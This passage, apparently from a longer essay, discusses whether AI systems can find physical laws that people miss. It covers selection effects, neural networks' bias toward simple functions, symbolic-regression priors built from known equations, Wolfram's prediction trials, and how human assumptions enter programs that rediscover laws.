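In another respect, tests that use altered laws may be too hard, because real laws fit together. Hamming's argument from geometry, for example, lets a physicist guess the 1/r² in Newton's law of gravitation before measuring anything. If someone changes the exponent to 1.5 and leaves the rest of physics alone, that reasoning gives the wrong answer. These tests therefore penalise a system for using knowledge that would often help with a real unknown law. How much it would help depends on how closely the law resembles those in the training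 text, which a later section discusses.

Newly discovered laws avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues collected relations from 23 papers published between April and September 2026, dates chosen so that the models should not have seen the relations in training. With four measurements, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula for 21% of these relations, compared with 67% of the classical laws. The selection effect would produce a gap in this direction, but so would the model's memory of the classical laws, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The altered versions don't settle it either, because the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

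The new relations probably resemble the undiscovered laws more closely than Newton's law of gravitation does. But people found all of these relations too, using existing instruments and quantities they had already defined.

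## The reply that machines find different laws easy

The laws in the textbooks are ones that people were able to find, and a machine might be good at finding others. This selection effect lowers a machine's expected success on unknown laws only to the extent that laws that are hard for human scientists to find are also hard to find by the machine's method.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Suppose there are 100 laws. Fifty are easy for people to find, and people have found all of those and none of the rest. A machine can also find 50 of the 100, and most of those are laws that are easy for people too.

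| | Machine-easy | Machine-hard | Machine's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-easy (all known) | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Human-hard (all unknown) | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The machine scores 80% on the known laws but 20% on the unknown ones. If the two kinds of difficulty were independent, each of the four groups would contain 25 laws, and the machine would score 50% on both sets of laws.

In this example, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is 0.6, and success falls by the same amount, 60 percentage points. With other shares of easy laws the two numbers would differ, but success would still fall only if the correlation were positive. Known laws aren't enough to calculate the correlation, because it also depends on the bottom row of the table, where nobody has any laws to test.

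Although this machine finds only 20% of the known laws, it could add ten new ones to the 50 that people already have, because human science hasn't yet found the laws that are hard for people but easy for the machine. A machine that found exactly the same laws easy as people do would find every known law but no new ones.

Once the machine had found its ten laws, though, the remaining 40 would be hard for both people and the machine, and making progress on them would require a different method.

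### Inquirers with other senses and concepts

The laws that are hard for machines to find may differ from those that are hard for people, partly because machines can learn from data that people never experience. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), points out that human brains get most of their training from the senses. People have seen the equivalent of billions of images but have never directly experienced the motions of molecules. A neural network could be trained from the start on chemical data, financial transactions or interactions between organisms, and might detect regularities that people overlook.

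Wolfram thinks that if a network can find a regularity, the right way of displaying the data would quite likely make it obvious to people too. He allows for exceptions, such as patterns in three-dimensional volumes, where people struggle to tell one fluffy cloud from another.

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher uses aliens to make a more general argument. He describes science as a transaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it depends on their bodies, biology and society as well as on nature. Alien science might therefore be as inaccessible to us as the science of the remote future.

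In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, the philosopher Michael Vlerick (2017) distinguishes between representations of the world that biology could make hard for people to reach and those it could make impossible to reach. Similarly, chess players seldom reach some legal positions because they follow guidelines such as protecting the queen, while other positions can't arise under the rules. Vlerick adds that even if some representations are out of reach, people may still be able to represent the same part of the world in another way. Biology would produce the selection effect even if it only made some laws harder to reach.

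According to Vlerick, instruments don't fully remove this bias, because people extend their senses gradually from what they can already detect. They could see the Sun with the naked eye, but they needed telescopes to see Jupiter's moons, and they needed both special equipment and a theory to recognise the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Nobody can deliberately build a detector for something they have no reason to suspect exists.

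People also start with expectations about how things behave. Vlerick describes experiments in which babies between three and eight months old looked longer at events that seemed physically impossible, such as one object passing through another. The babies appeared to expect objects to move each other only by touching. Some of Newton's contemporaries objected to his theory of gravity because it had objects acting on each other across empty space. A program given only the positions of planets would not start with that expectation.

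The philosopher Norman Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, goes further and suggests that aliens might calculate orbits without using mass, length or time, or many other human concepts. His evidence is that some 19th-century physicists did without mass as a basic quantity. They defined a body's mass by the acceleration it causes, so a planet at distance r from the Sun accelerates at

a = M/r²,

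where M is the Sun's mass in units of length cubed divided by time squared. The constant G disappears. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius R that takes time T, M = 4π²R³/T², so an astronomer can work out M from one planet and use it for all the others.

This shows that the usual list of basic quantities is partly a choice, but any physicist would recognise the law. Swartz's other example is stronger. In the 1920s, physicists developed two versions of quantum mechanics, one based on waves and one on matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each used existing mathematics, but a civilisation might have invented only one kind. The versions make the same predictions, but a problem that is easy in one can be laborious in the other. Different inquirers could therefore find the same laws in a different order.

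Swartz calls his views speculative and quotes Michael Arbib's opposing argument that a technological civilisation must have numbers and that its scientists would eventually recognise Newton's laws. In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently, or build technology without theories to explain it. IAI's *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* points out that laws can hold everywhere without everyone discovering them. But it also quotes the string theorist Thomas van Riet, who has no doubt that aliens will discover string theory.

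Nobody can settle this question without meeting aliens. Machines are easier to study, but they differ less from us than aliens might, because people choose the machines' data and often their concepts.

### Proteins and weather

The best evidence that machines find some problems easy that are hard for humans comes from predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Wolfram notes that it was never really practical to work out the shape from basic physics. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone of the chain to within about 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method typically placed it to within 2.8 ångströms.

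Weather forecasting is a harder test for the reply because the older methods were already good. They divide the atmosphere into cells and use the equations of fluid flow to calculate how the air in each cell changes. In a 2024 study, Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather data, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast time that Google compared. The European weather centre began regular forecasts with its own machine-learned model in February 2025.

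These successes support the reply, but people had already done much of the work. Battleday and Gershman call protein structure prediction an "easy problem", though they concede that it took a lot of engineering. It was easy in their sense because scientists had already specified the input (the amino acids), the output (the three-dimensional shape) and a way to score the answers. Scientists had also determined the shapes of many thousands of proteins by experiment, which gave AlphaFold 2 its training data. GenCast's training data came partly from a physics-based model, which meteorologists used to fill the gaps between past observations.

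Battleday and Gershman's "hard problem" is to work out what the problem should be. One of their examples is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Maxwell first limited himself to magnetism, which he pictured as spinning vortices in a medium. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he imagined small particles between them, like idle wheels between gears. He used the movement of these particles to represent electric current, then extended the model to static electricity and light. At each stage, he changed both the phenomena he was trying to explain and the model he used to explain them, which a network that predicts protein shapes never has to do.

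How good a prediction looks also depends on how much detail people need. Wolfram suspects that protein prediction seems successful partly because people care about a protein's general shape and recognisable features, such as spirals called alpha helices, rather than the exact position of every atom. In his examples, the predictions agree well with experiments for proteins whose structures look simple, but often less well for complicated ones. He adds that it is hard to know how a network would do on proteins with random amino acid sequences, which are very unlike its training data.

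### Whether a network that predicts has found a law

A trained network is already an equation of sorts. Each unit combines its inputs and applies a fixed formula called an activation function, so the whole network can be written out as one formula. GraphCast, the weather model that preceded GenCast, has about 37 million adjustable numbers, so its formula would be far longer than a typical textbook equation, which has 11 symbols. But a definition of law that leaves out length can't exclude a formula for being long.

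Generality is a better test. A weight on a frictionless spring follows

x = A sin(ωt),

where x is its distance from the resting point, t is the time, and A and ω are constants. Someone who has found this formula from a few swings can predict the thousandth. Wolfram trained a small network on part of such a curve. It reproduced that part fairly well but failed to continue it, and neither longer training nor a larger network solved the problem. With different activation functions, the network made different wrong predictions, whose shapes reflected the function it used. It had described a stretch of the curve without finding the rule behind it.

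Wolfram expects that a network trained on many kinds of mathematical function would continue the curve correctly. He doubts that this would count as science, because the network would be recognising something from its training data. But a physicist might solve the problem in the same way, so recognition alone doesn't rule out a law. The test is whether the prediction holds in new conditions.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data and then tested it on some of the most intense. The network underestimated them, failing to extrapolate from weaker storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast them there to some extent, because its training data included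 similar storms from other basins.

Ordinary laws have limits too. The ideal gas law fails near the point where a gas turns into a liquid, but physicists can say roughly where it fails and why. They usually have to find a network's limits by trial. A network that predicts well only in conditions like those of its training has not learned a general law. If it kept working far outside those conditions, there would be good reason to think it had learned one, even if nobody could read it.

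Researchers might also find a compact law inside a neural network. Wolfram thinks networks trained on proteins probably use regularities nobody has named, and that some may recur often enough to count as general scientific results, such as a common "meta-motif" in protein structure. If someone extracted such a pattern and confirmed it on new proteins, it would be a clear example of a law that is hard for humans to find but easy for machines.

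### Networks also prefer simple functions

Networks could have the same difficulties as people if they also favour simple patterns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this preference using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A simple one might copy its first input, while a very complex one would be a list of 128 answers with no pattern.

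The researchers first set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, by how well its list of answers could be compressed. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as

2^(−K).

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which almost cancelled out the networks' preference for simple functions. Simple functions were about as likely to appear as complex ones, despite being vastly outnumbered. Mingard and colleagues argue that this preference is a large part of why networks work so well on real data, which usually have simple patterns.

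They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The networks predicted simple functions well and very complex ones poorly. When the researchers weakened the networks' preference for simplicity, the networks got much worse on the simpler functions and still did poorly on the very complex ones.

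This is evidence that laws that are hard for humans to find tend to be hard for machines too. Networks may also favour laws that, like those in textbooks, involve few quantities. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many.

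But a rule that is short on paper can be hard for a network to learn. Take a rule that gives "yes" when an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Someone who knows all but one of those inputs can still only guess the answer, so a network that improves step by step gets little sign that it is close. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes related work on such rules, which showed that transformers' "extreme simplicity bias" can make them fail to learn from noisy data. The same rule can be easy for a different machine method. If three of 20 inputs matter, a program that tries every set of three needs at most 1,140 attempts.

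More data can also overcome the preference. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it with the minimum description length principle, which Desmond used to compare formulas. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and leaves errors that cost half a bit per observation. A complex rule takes 200 bits but leaves errors that cost only a tenth of a bit. With N observations, the complex rule gives the shorter total description when

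200 + 0.1N < 20 + 0.5N,

which means when N is more than 450. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this reasoning predicts. A network's preference for simplicity is therefore not a fixed ceiling, though it does make complex laws more expensive in data, as they are for people.

For old problems, some researchers would rather work against the preference for simple answers. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a difficult problem that has long resisted solution is unlikely to have a trivial one. It therefore recommends distrusting simple answers to such problems, and uses a small network to detect them. If the small network can solve the task, it has probably found a shortcut that won't work elsewhere. This advice applies the selection argument, but it fits less well for laws that people missed because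 they lacked an instrument or a concept. Ohm's law, for example, was short but was found late.

*Sometimes less is more* also mentions specially designed networks that are biased towards complex functions. But a general bias towards complexity gives little guidance, because there are so many complex functions. To find long laws efficiently, a machine would need a bias towards the right kinds of complexity, and nobody yet knows what those are.

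### Wolfram's trials and the limits of prediction

Some systems may be equally hard for people and machines to predict. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict its behavior with much less computation than the system itself performs. A stone falling without air resistance is reducible, because we can use ½gt² to find how far it has fallen after ten seconds without calculating its motion in between. For an irreducible system, finding the thousandth step requires working through roughly a thousand steps.

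Wolfram argues that irreducible systems are everywhere. He bases this on a principle he proposed, that the computations in nature are often as sophisticated as any that a person or an AI could perform. If so, neither can reliably predict what such a system will do without working through each step. The principle is not an established law of nature.

Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that someone can predict with limited effort. He says mathematical formulas have been so successful because science has concentrated on those pockets. On this view, known laws describe the pockets that people happened to notice. How strong the reply is then depends on how many other pockets a machine could notice, and Wolfram says we mostly don't know that.

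He tested networks on two systems whose rules he already knew. The first was a cellular automaton with a single row of cells. A network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters trained on 32 million examples and then had to continue new patterns. It predicted simple behaviour well, but its predictions of complicated behaviour were only vaguely right, and any slight error made all the later steps worse.

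The second was the motion of three bodies under gravity. A network had to predict their paths from their starting positions and velocities. It did reasonably well on fairly simple paths and worse as they became more complicated. Wolfram takes this failure as further evidence that three-body motion is irreducible. That inference is weak, because the network could have missed a shortcut, just as people can miss a law that exists. His networks were small, and he says that future innovations could improve the results dramatically and perhaps change his overall conclusions.

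Both trials also tested prediction from known rules rather than discovery of the rules, and one can be much harder than the other. Suppose each cell of an automaton is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule is then a table with eight entries, which anyone can usually fill in from a few rows of output, but predicting row one million may still take a million steps. Wolfram's trials are therefore better evidence about the limits of weather and protein prediction than about whether a machine can find new laws.

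In another experiment, more relevant to noticing regularities, Wolfram gave a network pictures of many cellular automata, and it arranged them by similarity. The arrangement came close to reproducing the four classes of behaviour he had identified himself in 1983. He suggests that networks make judgements similar to people's because their structure resembles that of brains. If he is right, giving a network unfamiliar data may not be enough to make it notice very different things from what people notice.

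### Searches without expectations

Some of Wolfram's best examples of discovery by machine involve no neural network. In 1981, he had a computer run all 256 of the black-and-white automaton rules just described. He had assumed that simple rules would produce simple patterns, but rule 30 produced one so irregular that it looks random. In 2000, he searched systematically for the simplest axiom from which all of basic logic follows. The shortest one then known used nine operations, and the computer found one with six. He says he could never have constructed it himself.

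A program that tries every formula can find short results that people would think too strange to try. It can't do the same for long ones, because Desmond estimated that even with better code, an exhaustive search would reach only about 13 symbols. Such a program could therefore be very useful for finding short laws that people have overlooked, provided that the data include the right quantities.

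In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's AI. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. These results show that problems that are hard for people need not be hard for machines. They are weaker evidence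 about physical laws, because a computer can check a proof, which lets AI systems discard mistakes quickly and try again. A proposed law has to be tested against measurements, and if the decisive ones don't exist, someone has to build the experiment and wait for the result.

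## How human science is built into the machines

Machines that search differently from people are more likely to find laws that are hard for people to find. But today's programs draw heavily on human science. Many give higher scores to formulas that resemble known equations. People also choose the programs' variables, write the text that language models learn from and decide which results are worth keeping. *Automating the practice of science* observes that most work on discovering models by computer has only rediscovered existing knowledge, with possible exceptions in plasma physics and human decision-making.

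### Favouring formulas that look like known ones

Many formulas usually fit the same measurements about equally well, so a program needs a rule for choosing among them. The Bayesian machine scientist, which Roger Guimerà and others introduced in 2020, uses a prior, a probability assigned to each formula before the program uses the data. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) reports that the machine scientist's builders based this prior on 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia pages for equations named after people.

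Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, give the prior probability of a formula m as

p(m) = exp[−Σ(αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)],

where nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in the formula and the sum covers all the operations. The builders set the constants αₒ and βₒ so that, without any data, the program generates formulas with roughly the same mix of operations as the collection. The program then adds −ln p(m) to a measure of how badly the formula fits the data, and the formula with the lowest total wins.

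Such a prior can make formulas with unusual operations much less probable from the start. If an operation's frequency falls with its rank r as e^(−r/3), as Constantin and colleagues found, an operation of rank 15 is e⁴, or about 55, times less common than one of rank 3. A formula that uses the rarer operation in place of the common one starts out about 55 times less probable. If each measurement raises the odds of the true law against its closest rival by 10%, it takes 42 measurements to make up for one such operation and 84 to make up for two.

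Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that the effect of the prior stays the same size while the evidence grows with the data, so with enough measurements the prior stops mattering. But a formula with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however much data is collected. Any program that builds formulas from a fixed list of operations gives a prior probability of zero to every formula it can't build from that list.

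A prior can do more damage if it also guides the search, because more measurements can't favor a formula that the program never tries. Constantin and colleagues suggest starting the search from formulas with the usual mix of operations and making random changes that preserve this mix. A formula with three operations of rank 15 would then turn up about 160,000 times less often than the same formula with three operations of rank 3 in their place.

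Drawing symbols at these frequencies, instead of equally from the 19 kinds in the Feynman set, makes the search much smaller. It is roughly like choosing from only 8 kinds, which reduces the number of likely ten-symbol formulas by a factor of several thousand.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, also took the order of operations into account. Counting operations gives sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin x₀ + sin x₁ the same probability, although a physicist would expect the second more often. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on 161 scientific equations to learn which operations tend to appear inside which others. They then ranked formulas for the expansion of the universe using this model and the same 1,590 supernovae as in Desmond's search. The table shows the top four formulas for H², where H is the expansion rate, x is 1 + z, and θ₀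 and θ₁ are adjustable constants.

| Rank | Without the known equations | With the known equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀x^x | (2x² + 1)/θ₀ |
| 2 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | (2x² + 1/x)/θ₀ |
| 3 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | (x² + 2x)/θ₀ |
| 4 | θ₀x^(x^θ₁) | θ₀ + θ₁x³ |

x^x dropped out of the top four only because scientists hardly ever use it. Units don't rule it out, because x is a pure number here. The last formula on the right is the Friedmann equation, which was not among the 161 equations, so the program did more than look it up. But the top-ranked formula still came out about 5.6 times more probable than the Friedmann equation.

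Most cosmologists would call the list on the right an improvement, but they already had good reasons to believe the Friedmann equation. If the universe really did expand according to an odd formula, the same prior would have ranked that formula lower. This happened in a test where the true formula was √x. The method without known equations always chose √x, but the method with them often ranked it third, probably because the 161 equations contain more powers than square roots. The prior did help identify 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a shape with many uses in science, from fewer data points. But across the standard test formulas, the method without the prior usually did best.

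The prior also reflects arbitrary habits in how equations are written. In one case, it made dividing by an adjustable constant about 1.5 times as probable as multiplying by such a constant, although both can describe the same curves.

Researchers already use this prior on open problems. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) applies it to the distribution of dark matter around galaxies and clusters, for which nobody knows the right formula. The plausibility assigned to a description of dark matter therefore depends partly on equations from Feynman's lectures of the 1960s.

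This filter is easy to remove. *Incorporating Background Knowledge* notes that a researcher can set the prior to a constant, though the paper introduces a special prior for how molecules stick to surfaces. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo warn that giving every formula the same probability means expecting a complex law, since there are exponentially more complex formulas than simple ones. It is probably better to keep the preference for short formulas and drop the one for familiar operations. The search then needs more time or data when known physics is a good guide.

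The prior works well when the new law resembles the old ones. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that their method has the best possible average performance if laws are drawn from the distribution that the prior describes. But the prior is based on known equations, which may be a biased sample. Because the prior is explicit, a researcher can run the program with and without it and look closely at any formula that does well only without it.

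### Supplying the variables and the mechanics

People also help programs by choosing the variables and building in parts of the answer. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A neural network first learned to predict each body's acceleration. A symbolic regression program then looked for a formula that matched the forces inside the network. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was

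**F** = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³,

where **r** is the line from one body to the other and r is its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation with the direction included.

Nobody gave the program the masses. The network estimated them with an average error of about 9%, which fell to 1.6% when the researchers put the formula in place of the network's own force calculation and fitted the masses again. But they had supplied a good deal else:

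- **Newton's second law.** The network divided the total force on each body by one adjustable number, which therefore played the role of mass.
- **Newton's third law.** The forces between two bodies were always equal and opposite.
- **Symmetry.** The network saw only relative positions, and the researchers rotated the whole solar system at random during training.
- **Coordinates.** They gave the network distances and directions instead of x, y and z, and used the logarithm of the distance.
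- **The distance r.** They added it as an extra input for the formula search.

The program could not have written Newton's law exactly without r as an extra input. Its search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and calculating r from three coordinates takes a square root.

The data also contained human physics. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates orbits using models of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. So the program rediscovered gravitation partly from the results of gravitational calculations.

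Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery depended on built-in assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) comments that these particular assumptions promoted candidates consistent with known laws. That helps if the new law agrees with Newton's mechanics, but this network could not have found a force that violates Newton's third law, as the magnetic forces between two moving charges can.

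A program's assumptions can be much harder to see. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that their program had found laws of motion from experimental data without any prior knowledge of physics. The program looked for formulas whose value stays constant as a system moves, as energy does without friction. Many useless formulas are also constant, so it needed a score to pick out the interesting ones.

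Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined this score. They proved that, for systems with more than two variables, the published version gives every formula the same value, so it can't have produced the results. They then worked out what the program had probably used. For a position x and its velocity v, one version of the score would be high when

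v̇ ∂f/∂v + v ∂f/∂x = 0,

where ∂f/∂v is how fast f changes with v if x stays the same, and ∂f/∂x is the reverse.

For an object that moves along a single line, this condition requires only that f stay constant, which presupposes no mechanics. For a system with several positions, it requires the changes in f due to each position and its velocity to cancel separately. The changes in a constant quantity don't have to cancel this way, but Hillar and Sommer note that the changes in energy do if the system obeys Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics. If the plus sign is replaced with a minus, the condition can become Newton's second law. They concluded that the claim to have used no prior physics appears to be false.

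*Science* rejected their comment, and their account of the score is partly a reconstruction, but the proof about the published version takes only a few lines of algebra. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* still repeats the original claim that the program needed no prior knowledge of physics.

If energy satisfies the condition above, so does any function of it, such as its square. Hillar and Sommer therefore suspect that the program returned energy only because it limited the length of formulas. They proposed keeping the physics and making it explicit by putting Hamilton's equations into the score, which picks out a single formula for the energy.

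In *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), de Silva, Higdon and colleagues show what can happen when a program gets less help. They used hand-held video of ten balls, each dropped twice from a bridge about 35 metres high. The program had to write each ball's acceleration as a sum of terms from a list of ten, made from the height, the velocity and their products. When it fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a height term that doesn't belong, and two left out air resistance.

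The researchers then required all the balls to use the same terms, though with different constants. Only a constant and a velocity term remained, which is a fair approximation to gravity plus air resistance. The table shows some of the resulting accelerations, in metres per second squared. A falling ball has a negative velocity v, so a minus sign before the v term means the air slows the ball.

| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
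|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Plastic ball with holes | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

The constant should be about −9.8 for every ball. Someone who took the table at face value would conclude that gravity accelerates each ball differently, and that air makes basketballs fall faster. De Silva and colleagues argue that Galileo made an intuitive leap when he proposed the same acceleration for all falling bodies, and that a program fitting data would not have reached the same idea. He also used ramps, which greatly reduce the effect of air, but he had to suspect that air mattered before he had a reason to use them.

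Researchers could remove much of this help. AI-Newton, for example, derived the concept of mass and Newton's second law without being given either, though from simulated experiments that its builders had chosen. A program without assumptions is likely to fail on messy data from an uncontrolled situation, as one did with the falling balls.

Some assumptions are also safer than others. Similar objects probably follow the same law even when nobody knows that law, so the assumption that rescued the falling-ball equations should do little harm elsewhere. Using distance as a variable helps only if the unknown law depends on distance. Building in Newton's third law is riskier still, because the program then can't discover exceptions to it. A researcher who wants to find unfamiliar laws could drop the most specific assumptions first and see whether the answer changes.

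### Learning from human text

Large language models learn from far more than 161 equations. Their training text includes physicists' concepts, favourite kinds of formula and reasons for thinking a problem matters. It contains a great deal about gravity but nothing about quantities that nobody has defined. The models' resulting preferences work much like a prior, but they are spread over billions of parameters, so nobody can read them from a list of constants or switch them off.

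How much this knowledge helps depends on how closely the new law resembles those in the text. It should be most useful for corrections and for new effective laws in familiar quantities. In SciLaws-Bench, however, recalling a published law didn't seem to help models find what researchers had added to it. If the law needs a new quantity, the text may even be misleading.

One way to measure how much a model inherits from human science would be to train it only on text from before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. The model could not have memorized the answer, but it would still inherit human concepts, including mistaken ones. A model trained on text from before 1760, for example, would learn from authors who mostly did not distinguish heat from temperature. It would also have much less training text than today's models.

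A more drastic option is to use no human text at all. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, trained a network with about 145 million parameters entirely on randomly generated formulas and data calculated from them. Training took about two weeks on a single graphics processor. The trained network proposed a formula for a new dataset in about ten seconds. Outside the range of the data, its formulas were more accurate than those of any other tested method that took less than a minute.

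The best slower methods did better when they had ten to a thousand times as long. On one set of 111 formulas, these included a method that uses the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. So doing without human text can reduce accuracy somewhat, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the extra time.

Even this network reflected many human choices. Wang and colleagues chose the list of operations, set their probabilities by hand, favoured short formulas and allowed at most ten variables. On test problems whose inputs were on very different scales from those in training, the network did worse than programs that search from scratch. All its training data came from formulas, so it had no examples of phenomena without one. The researchers tested it partly on 99 of the Feynman equations, so its score is mostly evidence about laws that people have already found.

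The main argument for keeping human text is that discovery involves more than fitting a formula to data. Wang and colleagues' network turns columns of numbers into a formula, but it can't suggest that a variable is missing or propose an experiment to find it. Language models can do both, partly because they have read how people did it, though not yet reliably. Researchers could combine the two by letting a language model plan the experiments while a program that uses no human text proposes the formulas.

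### Deciding which results to keep

Even a program with none of these biases would produce more formulas than anyone could check. Reading the 100 million candidates in the solar-system search at one a minute would take 190 years. So people, or rules people wrote, have to decide which ones deserve attention.

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI for physical problems, lists the usual standards for judging systems that propose hypotheses. Some, such as consistent units and good predictions outside the range of the data, have little to do with human taste. Two others, interpretability and physical plausibility, depend heavily on what people already understand. Another standard is whether the system recovers the correct expression, which researchers can check only when they already know that expression.

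Taste can also be part of the scoring rule. PySR, the program that Lemos and colleagues used for their formula search, compares each formula with the next simpler one and scores the gain in accuracy for each unit of added complexity. This rule gives low scores to long corrections that change very little, such as the 15-symbol term that general relativity adds for Mercury's orbit. Bartlett and colleagues note that the rule also considers only the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, so the true law is left out of the ranking if random errors make a wrong formula of the same complexity fit slightly better.

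Lemos and colleagues think scientists should state their preferences about what makes a good equation and treat the program's results as a shortlist for further experiments. They also give good reasons for wanting a readable formula. Physicists can combine it with other theories, and it can apply far beyond the original data. In their case at least, asking for a readable formula also improved accuracy, since the formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

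*Nobel Turing Challenge* proposes AI systems that do science on their own. They would generate and test hypotheses on a massive scale, and so rely less on people's sense of what is promising. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this can produce new concepts. The approach would also be expensive, because most of the hypotheses would be wrong and many would need laboratory experiments.

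An easier change would be to judge results first by how well they predict in new conditions, and only then by whether anyone understands them. Researchers would have to keep and test some formulas that look ugly or pointless. Most of these would probably fail, but a few might be laws that people would otherwise throw away.
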